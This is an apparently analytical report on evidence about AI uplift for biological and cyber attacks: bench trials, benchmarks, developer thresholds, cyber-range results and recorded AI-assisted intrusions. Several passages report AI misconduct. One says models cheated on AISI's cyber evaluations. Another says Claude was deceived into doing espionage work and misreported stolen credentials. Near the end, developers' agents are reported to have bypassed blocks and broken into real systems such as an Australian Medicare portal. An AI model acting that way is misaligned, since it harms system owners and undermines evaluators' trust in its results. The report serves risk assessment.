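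In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had asked for the right ones, but only 12 completed the task, so a lack of hands-on skill looked like the main barrier. But many had ordered several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found from the notebooks that 27 people used a wrong combination in their last attempt and four more used the wrong method. That left 29 of the 60 who could have succeeded at the bench. The 12 successes are 41% of those 29, compared with 21% of the original 56.

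This considerably weakens the tacit-knowledge explanation, at least for this task. If all 60 people had started with a workable plan and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That rough estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may have been more careful or more able in general, and so better at lab work too. Rodriguez and colleagues present the 41% as an upper bound on the success rate.

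They report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and cope better with badly written questions. They therefore expect that a new trial could find greater uplift. That seems reasonable, but it is based on checking the models' advice, not on watching novices follow it. Virus production, which few people completed, may also depend more on skill than DNA assembly does.

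Using a robot is another way to make up for a lack of laboratory skill. Chan and colleagues describe laboratory experiments in which a robot followed scripts written by an OpenAI model and assembled DNA as intended. Other AI systems have run robots that grow cells about as well as people do. A lone attacker is unlikely to own such equipment, so for now robots matter more for organised groups and for people who already work in a well-equipped laboratory.

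### What knowledge tests measure

Bench trials are rare, so much of the public argument relies on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions for scoring models. The best known in this field is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about what has gone wrong in an experiment and how to fix it. The scores below come from Zhang and colleagues, Chan and colleagues, and the May 2026 Hindustan Times article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

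| Who took the test | Score |
|---|---|
| Novices with the internet | 5% |
| Expert virologists with the internet | 22% |
| Novices with mid-2025 models | 28% |
| Best model when the test came out in 2025 | About 44% |
| Latest models in May 2026, without a human | 55–61% |

The bench trial used models that already beat experts on this kind of test, which is meant to capture practical experience as well as textbook facts, and its novices still mostly failed. These scores therefore may not mean that anyone with a chatbot has better advice than a specialist could give. Experts wrote the questions in technical language and included the details that matter. Hong and colleagues point out that novices, unlike experts, often can't spot a bad answer or ask a better follow-up question.

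Some newer tests are meant to be closer to real laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* describes 100 tasks that use raw experimental data, because older benchmarks built around charts and images from published papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday results. For *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took 20 real decisions from the records of drug-discovery and genomics laboratories, hid what the scientists did next, and asked AI agents to choose the next step.

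The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the grading criteria. They were good at interpreting earlier experiments but rarely chose the right next one. Given a one-sentence hint, they often showed that they had the necessary knowledge, so they seem worse at deciding what matters than at recalling facts. The low scores are only somewhat reassuring, because the criteria follow what each laboratory actually decided, and an agent could lose marks for a sensible alternative. Drug discovery also involves searching for something unknown, which requires more decisions about what to do next than copying a published method does.

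*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews what these evaluations measure and how far they are from an estimate of real-world risk. To get from a test score to the probability of an attack, you would also need to know how many people want to carry one out, whether they would ask the right questions, whether they could obtain materials, and how often they would fail at each later stage. Benchmarks do not measure most of these. Low scores are more informative than high ones, because a model that fails basic questions probably cannot help much, while a high score does not show how large the danger is.

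Measuring uplift directly would not settle how much AI raises the risk of a human-caused outbreak. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* expected that if a repeat of the bench trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of such an outbreak would be only twice as high.

### What developers have found about their own models

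Developers cannot wait a year for each trial, so they base decisions on evidence they can gather faster. Anthropic uses two capability thresholds for help with chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. In 2026 it found that its strongest models had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Its June 2026 system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 states that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

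This is consistent with the bench trial, because a well-resourced group differs greatly from an undergraduate with eight weeks in a lab. Such a group can hire people with lab skills and may lack only specialist knowledge, which AI seems best at supplying. Chan and colleagues argue that individuals with some university training in biology may also gain more than complete novices, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant bench experience, so their trial did not measure how much a trained biologist would gain.

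Anthropic has tested people with more training, but on written plans rather than lab work. In a trial of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier 2026 model, 33 biologists with doctoral-level training wrote protocols for demanding biological scenarios. Those with AI earned 64% of the available marks, compared with 37% for those with the internet alone. Even the best plans were not fully viable. The result is more worrying than a benchmark score because these people could plausibly act on a good plan. But a grader can only judge whether a written plan looks workable.

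OpenAI's published evidence is mixed. Its system card for GPT-5.5 includes a test of troubleshooting laboratory protocols on which GPT-5.3 Codex scored 43.8%, below an expert baseline of 54%, although models had outscored experts on SecureBio's test. Whether a model appears to be above or below human level can depend on which experts a developer recruits and how long it gives them.

Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that major models could reliably write protocols for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments, according to Hindustan Times. The newspaper also reported that Google joined OpenAI and Anthropic in strengthening its precautions in 2025.

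A threshold finding is therefore a developer's judgement based on written plans, test scores and expert opinion. The developer also sells the model, so it has a motive to set the threshold high. So far the larger developers have more often erred towards caution, though advocates of a halt can fairly reply that this caution is voluntary. The CB-1 finding is hard to dismiss as publicity, because it obliges Anthropic to restrict its own product. It is also the strongest statement by any developer here that premise 1 already holds for some attackers.

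Those precautions can hinder legitimate users. In the computer trial, nearly nine in ten participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty with the safeguards of mid-2025 models. But when Turner used AI agents a year later to fact-check his review of biosecurity tests, he got refusals from nearly every model he tried and went back to proofreading it himself.

### Models that design biology

Chatbots learn mainly from text, while biological design models learn from gene and protein sequences. Design models predict the effect of changing a sequence, or propose new sequences with a desired property. Researchers use them to develop drugs and vaccines. A chatbot might help more people make a known biological weapon, while a design model might help a few experts make one worse than anything in nature. The second risk is closer to Anthropic's CB-2.

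In the most striking result so far, scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a Californian research non-profit, used the AI models Evo 1 and Evo 2 to design complete genomes for bacteriophages (phages). These viruses infect bacteria, not people. Watson's *KI-generierte Viren funktionieren im Labor*, a Swiss article on the study's publication in *Science* in August 2026, reports that the team picked 302 designs for testing from thousands of candidates. Sixteen produced working phages. A mixture of them could infect bacteria that had become resistant to a natural phage, so the researchers hope to use the method against antibiotic-resistant infections.

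The training data excluded viruses that infect humans, animals or plants, but how well this precaution works depends on whether someone can retrain the model. Two biosecurity experts at Johns Hopkins University warned in the same journal that no rules yet guarantee the safe handling of AI-designed viruses.

*Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* (eukaryote, 2026), by a pseudonymous blogger with an academic background in phages, argues that the designs were much less original than the publicity implied. The post compares the work to training a language model on 15,000 poems, including 134 copies of one famous poem, and then giving it that poem's first line, so that it produces a variation on the original. Chan and colleagues also cite research showing that the working genomes closely resemble known ones, but they do not find this reassuring, because a close relative of a dangerous virus could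 be dangerous too.

Designers get better results when they change less. Radical Numerics, a company founded by members of the Evo team, had its model rewrite a single gene in a well-studied phage. According to TechRadar's *A human subject has been injected with an AI-designed virus* (2026), 69.9% of the variants with 11 to 15 changes still worked, against 4.8% of variants with random changes. The company says doctors have given the resulting phages to a patient with a resistant infection. It has not published the patient's outcome, so this is not yet evidence that the treatment works.

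Chan and colleagues know of no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen and researchers then confirmed that it worked. Designing one would be harder than designing a phage, which has a tiny genome and only has to infect bacteria in a dish. A virus that could cause a pandemic would have to multiply in human cells, spread between people and escape their immune defences, and a change that improves one of these traits can worsen another. Testing for these traits would also be slow and dangerous, and there is no safe equivalent of spreading bacteria on a plate and seeing which ones die.

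Few people could use a design model in this way, because they would need advanced training, a laboratory and a supplier willing to make the DNA. Chatbots may widen that group. Chan and colleagues report that Claude, working on its own, has already designed new proteins that worked in laboratory tests, so a user may no longer need to master the specialised software. Getting the tools is little obstacle, since 61.5% of the biological AI tools rated as potentially dangerous in a survey that Chan and colleagues cite were fully open-source.

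## Tests of AI models on simulated networks and industrial systems

Biology trials use harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, but researchers can test cyberattacks directly on copies of computer networks. Attacking a copy takes much the same work as attacking a real network, and an AI model can do all of it without a novice to carry out the steps. The evidence that models can do dangerous work is therefore stronger for cyberattacks than for biology. The main uncertainty is how closely the copies resemble the networks that companies and utilities run.

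### How a cyber range works

A cyber range is a simulated network that researchers let a model attack. Many of the public results from these tests come from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that often tests models before their release. AISI used to rely on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model finds a weakness in one system and retrieves a hidden piece of data as proof. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that these challenges were too simple and unrealistic for advanced systems. They test one skill at a time, while a real intruder must link dozens of steps across many machines.

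Researchers typically give the model a starting point and a goal, then record how many steps of the attack it completes. A run counts as solved only if the model reaches the end. They repeat the test, often ten times, because the same model can make different choices each time. They also limit the number of tokens (fragments of text) the model can read and write. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run on its first ranges and found that the strongest model was still improving when it reached the limit.

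An unreliable model can still succeed if someone runs it repeatedly. If each attempt at a range has an independent 30% chance of success, someone who tries ten times has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. A failed attempt on a range uses only computing time, but a clumsy attempt on a real network can alert the owner and make later attempts harder.

### The 32-step attack

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Anthropic's newer Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and completed all 32 in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had finished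 in dozens of combined attempts.

In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. Chance could easily explain a difference between three and six in samples this small.

Sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger of Mythos Preview when it restricted access to the model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) records one of their arguments, that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. AISI's results fit that comparison, but they don't show that Mythos Preview was weak, because both models could take over a small, poorly defended network.

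By July the range was almost too easy for the top models. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, and both nearly completed the full simulation, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

### How long a task models can complete

AISI also tracks progress with a larger set of separate tasks, each testing a narrower skill. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, by timing experts on over a third of the tasks and using experts' estimates for the rest. It then uses a model's successes and failures to calculate the length of task the model would complete 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. The figure is the human's working time, not the model's, and applies only to tasks similar to those in the set.

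In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, which would multiply it by about 2.8 in a year. In February 2026, it revised the doubling time since late 2024 to 4.7 months, which would multiply the length by about 5.9 in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says it is unclear whether they were an exception or the start of a faster trend.

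The estimate of 4.7 months does not depend on any one model. Leaving out each model in turn gives a figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and METR's separate tests of software engineering imply 4.2 months. The test set is a bigger problem, because only six tasks take a human eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, so the tests could not establish where it would start to fail.

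It did so even though AISI allowed only 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of the limit on its ranges. AISI keeps the limit low so that it can compare new models with old ones, and acknowledges that the results understate what models can do. The measure is therefore more useful for tracking the pace of improvement than for judging how capable the latest models are. Even the pace is uncertain, because AISI later found that raising such limits changes how fast the most capable models appear to improve.

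Scores can also be too high. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that cheats can score well without the skill the test is meant to measure, so evaluators have to read what it did as well as count its successes.

### A network with no planted way in

AISI planted weaknesses in The Last Ones, so the model always has a route to find. It planted none in Zero Energy, a harder range that simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building the range with help from the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according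 to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two models had cracked its hardened cyber range. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it finished, and an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth. The fastest run took five hours, which was the figure reported in headlines. The median time and cost were 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, which had led on The Last Ones in July, failed every time.

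AISI set up the network incorrectly, which let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without login credentials. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's description of this as "a position of assumed compromise". The result is therefore much stronger evidence of what the models can do once they are inside a network than of whether they could get in. AISI had also switched off one Windows security feature that did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest patches.

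The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as saying that the findings are "a floor, not a ceiling". This is a reasonable description of the models' abilities, since better tools, a larger budget or a human guide might improve their results. It would be wrong to apply it to their chances against a real company, which may have defences that the range lacked.

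Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, similarly said the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. This matters for premise 1 because a criminal who wants money can usually choose a badly defended victim.

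AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which the biology trials were designed to test. A trial may be unnecessary for novices, because if a model can do the whole job for someone who could not otherwise attack a network, the entire attack is due to the model. A skilled intruder would mainly save time and be able to attack more targets. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, $10,000 would pay for about 60 runs, but the attacker would also need a way into each network and a model with its safeguards switched off.

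### OpenAI's Critical level

Three months earlier, in September 2026, OpenAI had itself named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its Preparedness Framework, which sets its capability thresholds. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes two ways for a model to qualify. One is to find previously unknown flaws across hardened systems and develop working exploits for them, without human help. The other is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal.

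Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in the model's training data, so it built a second test from 20 serious browser flaws that had been made public more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test too. It also found and used two flaws that it had not been given, which OpenAI said it was reporting to the software's maintainers. Finding and using these two flaws is better evidence for the first criterion than the perfect score, because there were no published answers that the model could have learned in training.

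The designation describes the model's capabilities, not what every customer can do with it. OpenAI obtained these results with a form of access that ordinary users do not have.

Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models, also tested Astra, including on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
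| Real systems, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Real systems, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Real systems, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Real systems, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| Multi-stage attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |

Astra's gains are large, but it failed more than half the time at every level above Easy and solved no Elite challenges. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, which suggests that the difficulty labels are only a rough guide. Zero Energy later gave OpenAI's designation independent support, especially on the second criterion, because AISI gave the models an objective and no hints. The support is partial because nobody was defending the network.

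### Industrial systems

An attacker who wants to cause physical damage at a power or water company has to affect its operational technology, not just its office network. AISI's Cooling Tower range simulates such an attack in seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). Mythos Preview could not complete it in April 2026. A newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts the following month, the first time any model had succeeded.

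In the April test, the model got stuck in the ordinary computer network before it reached the industrial part, so its failure was less reassuring than it appeared. Utilities whose office and control systems are well separated can take some comfort from this. But it also means that a model with no special knowledge of industrial equipment could become more dangerous to a utility just by getting better at ordinary intrusions.

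Frenos, a cybersecurity company, produced the largest set of results on industrial systems. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, reports that Frenos ran nearly 17,000 tests on ten AI models. These included 2,520 attempts to plan a complete attack on industrial systems such as the software that monitors water treatment. The models received information about possible targets and had to work out the steps to a specific objective.

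Three models succeeded in roughly 90% of attempts. Three others that Frenos also considered frontier models succeeded in only 17.9% to 31.9%. The best foreign open-weight model succeeded in 36.2%, and the best American one in 5.2%.

Frenos did not name any of the models, so outsiders cannot check the results or learn why frontier models differed so much. Some may have planned badly, while others may have refused to help, and these explanations have very different implications for safety. Frenos also sells cybersecurity, so it has a commercial reason to publicise alarming findings. But it used a fairly simple setup, and says that a better one could have raised the scores.

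A 90% success rate at planning attacks does not imply the same rate at carrying them out, because the models had information that a real attacker would have to gather and did not have to execute their plans. A plan that fits the network diagram can still fail if an operator has since replaced a controller or changed a setting. Anthropic's trial with biologists had the same limitation. Cooling Tower is better evidence that a model can act on its plans, although it is only one simulated site.

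### What the ranges leave out

Some differences between simulated and real networks make the models look more dangerous than they are, and others make them look less dangerous.

| Missing from the test | Likely effect on the result |
|---|---|
| Staff who watch for intruders and respond | Overstates success against a well-defended organisation |
| The work of getting into the network | Overstates success from outside |
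| The model's usual safeguards | Overstates what an ordinary customer could do, but not what someone with an unrestricted model could do |
| The size and complexity of a large company's network | Probably overstates success, because there is more to search |
| Neglected old systems and users who make mistakes | Probably understates success, because these are often easy ways in |
| Better tools, a larger budget or a human guide | Understates success |
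| Varied and fragile industrial equipment | Overstates control over the outcome, but understates accidental damage |

The most important omission is probably human defenders. AISI's first ranges had no defensive tools and did not penalise a model for actions that would set off an alarm. Zero Energy had automated protection, but nobody to investigate an alert or disconnect a machine. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted over 15 hours, long enough for a company with round-the-clock monitoring to notice and respond. A small firm whose only technician has gone home might not learn of the attack until the next morning. According to Diario TI, Haigh expects such attacks to be detectable but says this helps only if defenders react in time.

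Irregular's tests of individual skills provide a little evidence about stealth. Astra solved 20 of the 22 challenges at least once across three areas, one of which was evading defences. Solving a challenge once in repeated tries is much easier than staying hidden throughout a long attack. A model that had to avoid attention might also work more slowly or abandon a route that would otherwise succeed, so subtracting a fixed amount from AISI's results would not account for stealth.

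Sabin points out that industrial systems can be sensitive to unexpected traffic and commands, so an unsuccessful attack could still disrupt an essential service. That sensitivity might be a serious obstacle for an attacker who wants one precise effect, but it might not matter to someone who only wants to cut off the water supply. A cyber range that awards points for completed steps would count it as a failure if a model crashed the controls halfway through an attack.

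More realistic tests are possible, though expensive. For the sixteenth edition of Locked Shields, NATO's annual cyber defence exercise, the SANS Institute, a training organisation, prepared a working power-generation system with close to 70 physical industrial devices. Computer Weekly's *Sans Institute preps live systems for Nato cyber exercise* reports that 16 teams must keep the system running while human opponents attack it, and that the teams' mistakes can reduce or stop its output. The exercise trains people and does not test AI, but researchers could use a similar system to test whether defenders notice an AI model's attack in time and what happens to the equipment if they don't.

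## Recorded attacks that used AI

Attackers on real networks face some difficulties that the simulations leave out, because they have to break in from outside and somebody may be watching. By late 2026, spies and criminals had used AI to steal data from companies, banks and government agencies, and some attackers were preparing to use it against industrial equipment. In the best-documented cases, people still chose the targets, while AI did much of the technical work. Nobody has publicly confirmed a mass-casualty attack that depended on AI.

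### Espionage

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the first detailed account of an intrusion in which AI did most of the work. In mid-September 2025 the company noticed a group using Claude for cyberattacks, and it concluded that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

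The operators built a system that split each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude. They deceived Claude about the purpose of the work. Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and sorted the data it took. People picked the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to attack and deciding what to steal. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings before approving the break-in.

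Anthropic estimates, partly from the volume and pace of requests, that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. This figure measures activity, and software can generate a lot of activity without achieving much. Claude also claimed to have passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its claims. The group was professional and well funded, so the case shows AI saving skilled people's time. Anthropic's suggestion that less experienced groups could now do the same is a forecast.

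Taiwan's government has partly confirmed a later espionage case. Its Ministry of Digital Affairs said in August 2026 that overseas attackers had combined manual work with AI agents to target government agencies in July, according to the Singaporean broadcaster CNA's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign*. The details come from Dream, an Israeli security company that recovered the agents' working files. SC Media's *Taiwan confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on government systems* reports that the attacker mapped 21 connected systems, cracked 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records in about four days.

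Outsiders cannot check those figures because Dream declined to share its data. Dream did not name the victim, but the Financial Times identified the agencies as Taiwanese. SC Media describes the attack as one of the first known uses by a state of mainstream AI tools against a government, but Taiwan has not said that a state was responsible. Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026) reports only that the ministry blamed overseas hackers. Specialists who spoke to SC Media called the attack "near-autonomous" at most, because people had chosen the targets and set the objectives. One weakness was an interface that gave out employees' details without requiring a login.

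### Water and power

In January 2026 an unknown attacker broke into the office network of the water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area of Mexico. The break-in was part of a campaign against several Mexican public bodies from December 2025 to February 2026, in which the attacker stole a vast amount of government data and civilian records. The security firm Gambit Security recovered the attacker's files, and the industrial cybersecurity firm Dragos analysed more than 350 of them. Most were malicious scripts that AI had written.

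According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, Claude planned the intrusion and did most of the technical work, while OpenAI's GPT models processed the data that came back. The attacker had shown no interest in industrial equipment before Claude, told to gather information about the office network, found a server connecting that network to the utility's industrial systems. Claude identified the server as important and looked for a way in, but its attempts to guess the password failed. Dragos saw no sign that the attacker had reached the control systems.

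Claude supplied knowledge that the attacker apparently lacked, which looks like uplift, although nobody knows how far the attacker would have got without it. Mythos Preview got stuck in the office network in AISI's April test, but in Monterrey the AI found a way to the industrial systems within hours before failing to get past a login page.

Dragos would gain commercially from alarm, but it says that it has not seen attackers use autonomous AI to compromise and disrupt infrastructure, and that current models add no new capabilities specific to industrial systems. In Monterrey, Claude sped up the work, writing, testing and revising attack software in hours rather than the days or weeks it would traditionally have taken.

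By August the concern had spread to the programmable logic controllers (PLCs) that run industrial equipment. On 19 August 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI, the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency issued *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026). The advisory says attackers were also targeting other makes of PLC.

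The NSA's announcement (2026) describes the activity as targeted reconnaissance and capability development against controllers in the United States, using AI-generated code. According to *NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE, and EPA Warn of Active AI-Assisted Attacks* (Paganini, 2026), the code posed as legitimate monitoring software, and the warning covers every generation of the Siemens series, including its safety controllers. Attackers searched for internet-accessible devices that ran outdated software or had other weaknesses.

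None of this is a confirmed destructive attack, according to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*. Tenable's *Frequently asked questions about the active threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* says the attackers remain unidentified and may have been positioning themselves for later disruption. Tenable sells security products, but its reading is plausible, because a group that studies water and power controllers without stealing anything probably plans to use that knowledge later.

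Other attacks that summer did have physical effects. In July alone, CISA observed malicious activity against more than 100 internet-connected systems in the American water sector, with reports from at least 12 states, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms*. The agency said none of it had caused significant disruption. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* that in some towns the attackers changed the water pressure and officials advised people to boil their water as a precaution. She also cites a Telegraph report that Iran-backed hackers caused a four-day shutdown at a British power plant, which did not affect the country's wider supply.

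AI's part in these incidents is unclear. American officials said hackers were using an AI-generated script against a type of device that was key to the water attacks. That does not show that AI contributed to each attack, and details of the British case, including the type of plant, remain unknown. Experts told Sabin that attackers once had to obtain a controller or study its manuals before targeting it, and that AI reduces the time and expertise this takes. A group that had spent years studying American infrastructure, as suspected Iranian hackers have, would have gained less from AI.

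### Banks and extortion

South Korea has the best-documented case in finance. By 14 October 2026, its regulator, the Financial Services Commission (FSC), had counted 16 firms affected by suspected AI-driven attacks since the start of the month, according to The Korea Times' *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (2026). The firms included four banks, four savings banks, lenders, payment companies and cryptocurrency businesses. The attacks exposed about 100,000 personal records, but regulators found no evidence that attackers obtained account or card numbers.

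The number of firms attacked is a poor measure of the harm, because the number of customers affected varied widely between them. Shinhan Bank reported about 25,000 affected customers, while Hana Bank reported 89. The stolen data also included incomes and loan limits, which could help a fraudster pose as the victim's bank. The FSC's chairman warned of such scams in The Korea Times' *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (2026), but said there was no sign of leaked data that criminals could use directly to make payments.

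The attackers repeatedly probed systems used by employees, outside contractors and loan agents, rather than trying to penetrate the banks' core networks directly. Three of the largest victims had together spent nearly 124 billion won ($92 million) on information security the year before, which may have protected the core systems but left some entry points insecure. Regulators inspected 555 financial firms and found deficiencies at 130, including missing security patches and a lack of round-the-clock monitoring.

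Investigators found traces of a freely available AI attack program on a server that they believe the attackers used. According to The Korea Times' *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (2026), the security company CrowdStrike concluded that the attacker was probably a financially motivated Chinese speaker, possibly acting alone. It also found that the attacker mainly used a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. One file contained details of a 26-year-old security researcher, but the same user had earlier entered a birth date that would make them 19.

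Police have not ruled out an organised group. Experts quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Police open formal AI bank hack probe* say the program's use of Chinese does not identify the attacker, because anyone can download it. President Lee Jae Myung said on 6 October that "signs have emerged" of AI use in the hacks, according to The Business Times' *South Korea investigates possible use of AI in hacks on its banks* (2026).

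The attacks were a serious privacy breach, but none of the reports describes a failed payment system or a run on a bank. Their rapid spread across the sector is more worrying. If a lone attacker really did this in about two weeks, a group that wanted to disrupt banking could try many institutions at once. It would still have to get from a contractor's system to one that handles payments.

In a separate Korean case, police have suspects. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seven arrested for using generative AI to hack 90 organizations* reports that a group allegedly stole 8.2 million records from hospitals, universities, golf courses and other organisations. It then threatened to publish data from 38 of them unless they paid a total of 360 million won ($272,000), an average of about $7,000 each. The alleged ringleader taught himself from blogs and videos but had also worked in penetration testing, which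 means attacking a client's systems with permission to find flaws.

The headline gives AI a larger role than the evidence supports. The attacks began in September 2025, but the alleged ringleader started using AI extensively only in August 2026, two months before his arrest. Police say AI significantly expanded the operation, but the report does not include the number of victims after that point. People did the extorting, with an accomplice using the messaging service Telegram to recruit callers who phoned employees and pressed them to pay.

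### Faster attacks on the same weaknesses

By the time it issued its alert of 30 November 2026, CISA had responded to numerous incidents involving AI attack programs at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure, according to the government technology publication MeriTalk. The programs use language models to automate stages of an attack. CISA said in the alert that they let attackers "operate at a greater speed and scale" but do not change attackers' methods or the weaknesses they exploit. It did not say how many incidents there were or which agencies were affected.

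The FBI had issued a warning on 13 November about the program linked to the Korean bank attacks. Some intrusions that used it went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine. GPT-6.2 Astra, a much stronger model than those most of these attackers used, took a median of 15.4 hours to finish AISI's hardest range, which simulates a company. The times are not strictly comparable because the endpoints differ, but the real victims were probably much easier to break into than the simulated company.

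Speed helps an attacker because defenders need time to decide how to respond. Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems told Help Net Security that an alert can arrive within seconds, while deciding to take a working system offline may take an hour. The attack programs currently operate quickly rather than stealthily, so they should be fairly easy to notice, but noticing them is little help if staff must wait for permission to disconnect a machine.

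Roth argues that skilled attackers used to be scarce and concentrated on valuable targets, so everyone else faced only crude automated scans. AI agents are cheap enough to run against small organisations too, and can examine their forgotten websites and old software as closely as an expert would. A town water company that was safe mainly because no competent attacker had bothered with it loses that protection, even if AI never produces a new method of attack.

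CISA's finding supports the premise that AI gives attackers real help, at least in reaching more victims. It also weakens the premise that defences cannot keep up, because the known remedies should still work where organisations apply them. The FBI found that the attackers mostly used Chinese models, particularly DeepSeek's, partly because they were cheap and had no observable guardrails against this use. Better safeguards on American closed models would not have stopped those attackers.

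### Biology and chemistry

There is no comparable record of AI-assisted biological or chemical attacks. The Belfer Center's October 2026 paper treats the first major AI-enabled terrorist attack as still to come. But people planning violence have consulted chatbots. In January 2025, Las Vegas police said that a man who set off an explosion in a truck outside a hotel had asked ChatGPT about explosives. He was a serving US Army special forces soldier, so he may have needed little help. Even when a chat log proves that an attacker asked a question, it may not show whether the answer made any difference.

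The absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence about rare events. In the invented example above, one catastrophic attack succeeded every ten years on average if no defences stopped it. If attacks occurred at random at that rate, the chance of seeing none in three years would be about 74%. At one a year, it would be about 5%. Three years without a catastrophe are therefore strong evidence against a rate of one a year but very little evidence against one a decade, which would still be intolerable if each attack could kill millions.

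The cyberattacks above do not show how much AI would help someone carry out a biological attack. AI helped mainly by trying many routes quickly, and a failed login barely set the attackers back, but someone growing a pathogen cannot make thousands of attempts in an afternoon.

### Breaches by developers' own agents

The Hugging Face breach in July was one of at least two cases in 2026 in which an AI system broke into a real network without a human attacker. In September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, in June. The agent got around the blocks meant to keep it out and opened non-public files.

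Albanese said that investigators did not believe the agent had accessed personal information, and that three other systems might have been affected. The Business Times reports that representatives of OpenAI and Anthropic testified in Australia's Parliament on 6 October.

The models on AISI's hardest range started inside the network, but these agents gained access to real systems on their own. A statistics portal is probably not among a government's best-protected systems, so the Australian case provides little evidence about hardened targets.

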